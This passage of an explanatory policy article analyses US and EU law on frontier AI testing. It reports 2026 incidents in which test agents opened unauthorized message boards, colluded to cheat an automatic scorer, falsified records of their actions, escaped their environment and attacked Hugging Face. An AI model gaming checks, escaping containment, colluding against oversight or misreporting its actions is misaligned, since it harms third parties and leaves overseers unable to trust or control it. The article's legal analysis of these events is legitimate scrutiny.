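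Democrats will then be able to pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans there. Trump could also veto the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a bill that left stricter state laws in force would not provide. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

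## Do any of these rules reach research inside a laboratory?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model, tests it or uses it in its own research. California requires large developers to give it summaries of the risks they find in internal use, and people who are harmed may be able to sue. Several serious incidents in 2026 began in tests inside companies, where these laws have large gaps.

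### What happened during the tests

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each AI agent worked on a practice target in its own closed environment, and an automatic scorer checked the result. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes what METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found. On July 8, after deciding it could not solve its task honestly, an agent opened an unauthorized message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. Over the week about 1,200 used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

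An unreleased model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

According to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate or how much damage the agents had done, two questions that a court would want answered. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

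Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which its models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment. A law on safe testing would need to cover accidental internet access like this as well as cases like OpenAI's, in which the agents had to get out of the test environment themselves.

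METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggested that Congress make such investigations compulsory above a certain level of severity, with the kind of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash.

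### Which laws applied to the break-in

The federal computer crime statute prohibits people from intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The agents had no authorization, but an AI agent can't be a defendant, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove intent. The case would be stronger against a manager who kept running the same test after several escapes. Even then, a defence lawyer could argue that the manager was reckless but did not intend the next break-in.

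SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt, but its rule on models that deceive their developers might have applied. Agents falsified part of the record of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. But Greenblatt reports that they were usually trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring program is not deceiving the developer. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident would avoid this argument for any model it covered.

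Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but it would have to show that an attack of this kind was foreseeable. Courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of paying staff to investigate a break-in. They would award damages more readily if an agent had injured a patient or damaged a machine.

OpenAI also had a duty that most of its rivals did not. In 2025 it needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement requiring the company, among other things, to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. That agreement covers research directly, but it applies only to OpenAI.

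### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, making two legal claims. The suit was the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is fairly conventional. It would be harder to bring against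 a laboratory that had said nothing about its precautions, although Bonta also objects to the unauthorized access itself.

The second claim is public nuisance, conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In 2017 a California appeals court used nuisance law to make three companies pay for removing lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted it for homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The paint was in a very large number of homes, and the known harm from OpenAI's agents is much smaller, so Bonta has to rely heavily on possible future harm. But a nuisance need not involve a sale or a release, so nuisance law fits laboratory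 research better than most product law does.

Much of the case will probably depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI had called it "unprecedented". He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the trouble came before July 8, including the message boards in May and, Bonta alleges, access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew about these events at the time, they are good evidence for the state. If it discovered them only afterwards, they are better evidence about its monitoring than about what it could have foreseen.

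Bonta also cites OpenAI's warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks. A court could reasonably treat them as evidence that the company knew of the danger, but that would give other companies a reason to warn the public less. His objection that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments is weaker, because testers often need to see what a model can do without them. The more important question is whether OpenAI should have removed them in an environment that it could neither secure nor properly monitor.

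OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed what the company had done since July, including stronger safeguards and detailed technical and independent reports. Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread. That supports rules for the whole industry, but it is not a strong legal defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for sailing without working radios, even though most tugs had none.

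The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting its misleading communications about medical implants as separate violations.

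A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. No state law on frontier AI lets an official require this. But the order would bind only OpenAI, a judge would have to set technical conditions without an expert agency's help, and the case could take years. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had not released it, so a law that applied only on release would not have covered it.

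### Europe's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service.

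The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such tests because of the exemption. The Commission may disagree. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

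The Commission could argue from Article 55 that the exemption does not cover everything before release. The article tells developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce risks from the models' development as well as from their sale and use, which would make little sense if all work before release were exempt. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions" and that Hugging Face's servers were real. That argument looks weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had planned a closed one.

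The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it is weakest for tests of models that a company already sells. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe by July 8, OpenAI could not easily use the exemption for that model's part in the attack. It has a much better defence for the unreleased model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI could also point out that the attack came before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

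SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use, so California's rules may reach further into laboratories than the EU's, although the EU's fines are much larger.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request for the means to slow down is modest but useful, because a government can't enforce a limit on the pace of development if it can't measure that pace.

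Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an actual slowdown in September. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

- A company would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and not only before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
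- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- Companies could go beyond certain levels of capability only if their safeguards had improved enough.

Amodei's plan would apply to every stage at which the 2026 incidents began. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could reach the same stages, but his plan would require the assessments and the wait routinely. He opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

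Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep existing liability. A company that followed every federal rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. For example, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI even if a licensed tester had approved the test environment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the assessments would have much force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy, and he expects companies to write whatever satisfies the law. He also thinks that companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised, to protect their trade secrets. A statute could settle who decides what an evaluator may see, but it would be much harder to write a standard for a good risk assessment.

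Others want stricter limits. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

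### Would the plan protect Anthropic?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because of its fixed costs. He argued that large laboratories can absorb these costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

This is a good argument against requiring licensed testing for every custom model, but a weak one against the wait, because a company that adapts a small model to read invoices is not advancing the frontier and would have nothing to wait for. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is true, but it supports Sacks's argument, because a law that covered those models would put the costs on small companies.

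Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside evaluators would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Congress could reduce that problem with strict conflict-of-interest rules. The FRONTIER Act already includes some, and it would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were independent of the industry.

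Anthropic has itself delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. These delays make it less likely that Amodei only wants to slow his rivals. But Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one he wants Congress to require. A law that slowed every leading company equally would also help Anthropic keep its place among them.

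### How the wait would apply to one model

Suppose a company finishes training Model B on March 1. Its researchers already use Model A, which lets them work twice as fast as they could without AI. Model B would let them work three times as fast. Under a 60-day wait, they can't use B to develop Model C until April 30.

They can keep using A in the meantime. In 60 days they do as much as they would have done in 120 days without AI, instead of 180. They are then 60 days of unaided work behind, which takes 20 days to make up with B. The wait has therefore delayed Model C by 20 days, not 60. In general:

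delay = length of the wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new one)

If B made research 20 times as fast, the delay would be 60 × (1 − 2 ÷ 20) = 54 days. The wait slows a company most when its new model is far better than the last one, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown, and has little effect if the company improves its models in small steps.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be this short because companies would carry on with models that were only slightly worse. These figures depend on a very uncertain forecast. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce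 the risk, and the estimates suggest that the wait would provide only a fraction of that time. A 60-day wait could still be worthwhile because it would give people two months to study a model before it helped to build its successor.

A developer would have several ways to argue that the wait did not apply. Anthropic's voluntary version covers a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" and exempts safety work, and a statute with similar wording could lead to these disputes:

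| Developer's argument | Possible fix |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than A but not better than a rival's best model, so it does not advance the frontier. | Compare B with the models the company already uses. |
| B is only slightly better than A. (The company makes five such models in a year.) | Measure the total improvement since the last model that went through a full wait. |
| The researchers used an unfinished version of B, so the wait had not begun. | Cover unfinished versions too. |
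| B was doing safety work when it repaired software that the company also uses for training. | Keep records of what B does and let the evaluators inspect them. |
| B did not work on Model C. It only wrote the answers that trained a small model, which then did the work. | Cover models trained on B's answers. |

A strict rule covering unfinished versions could stop ordinary training, because companies constantly use partly trained models to decide what to do next in the same training run. Congress would have to distinguish improving B itself from using B to build something else, and that distinction is unclear if a company keeps updating one model instead of training new ones.

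The evaluators could establish what B had done, but someone else would have to decide whether the law allowed it. If the company could use B while an agency considered the question, a dispute that lasted 60 days would give the company everything it wanted. The law would need to keep the wait in force until the agency decided, and set a short deadline so that officials could not extend the wait by being slow.
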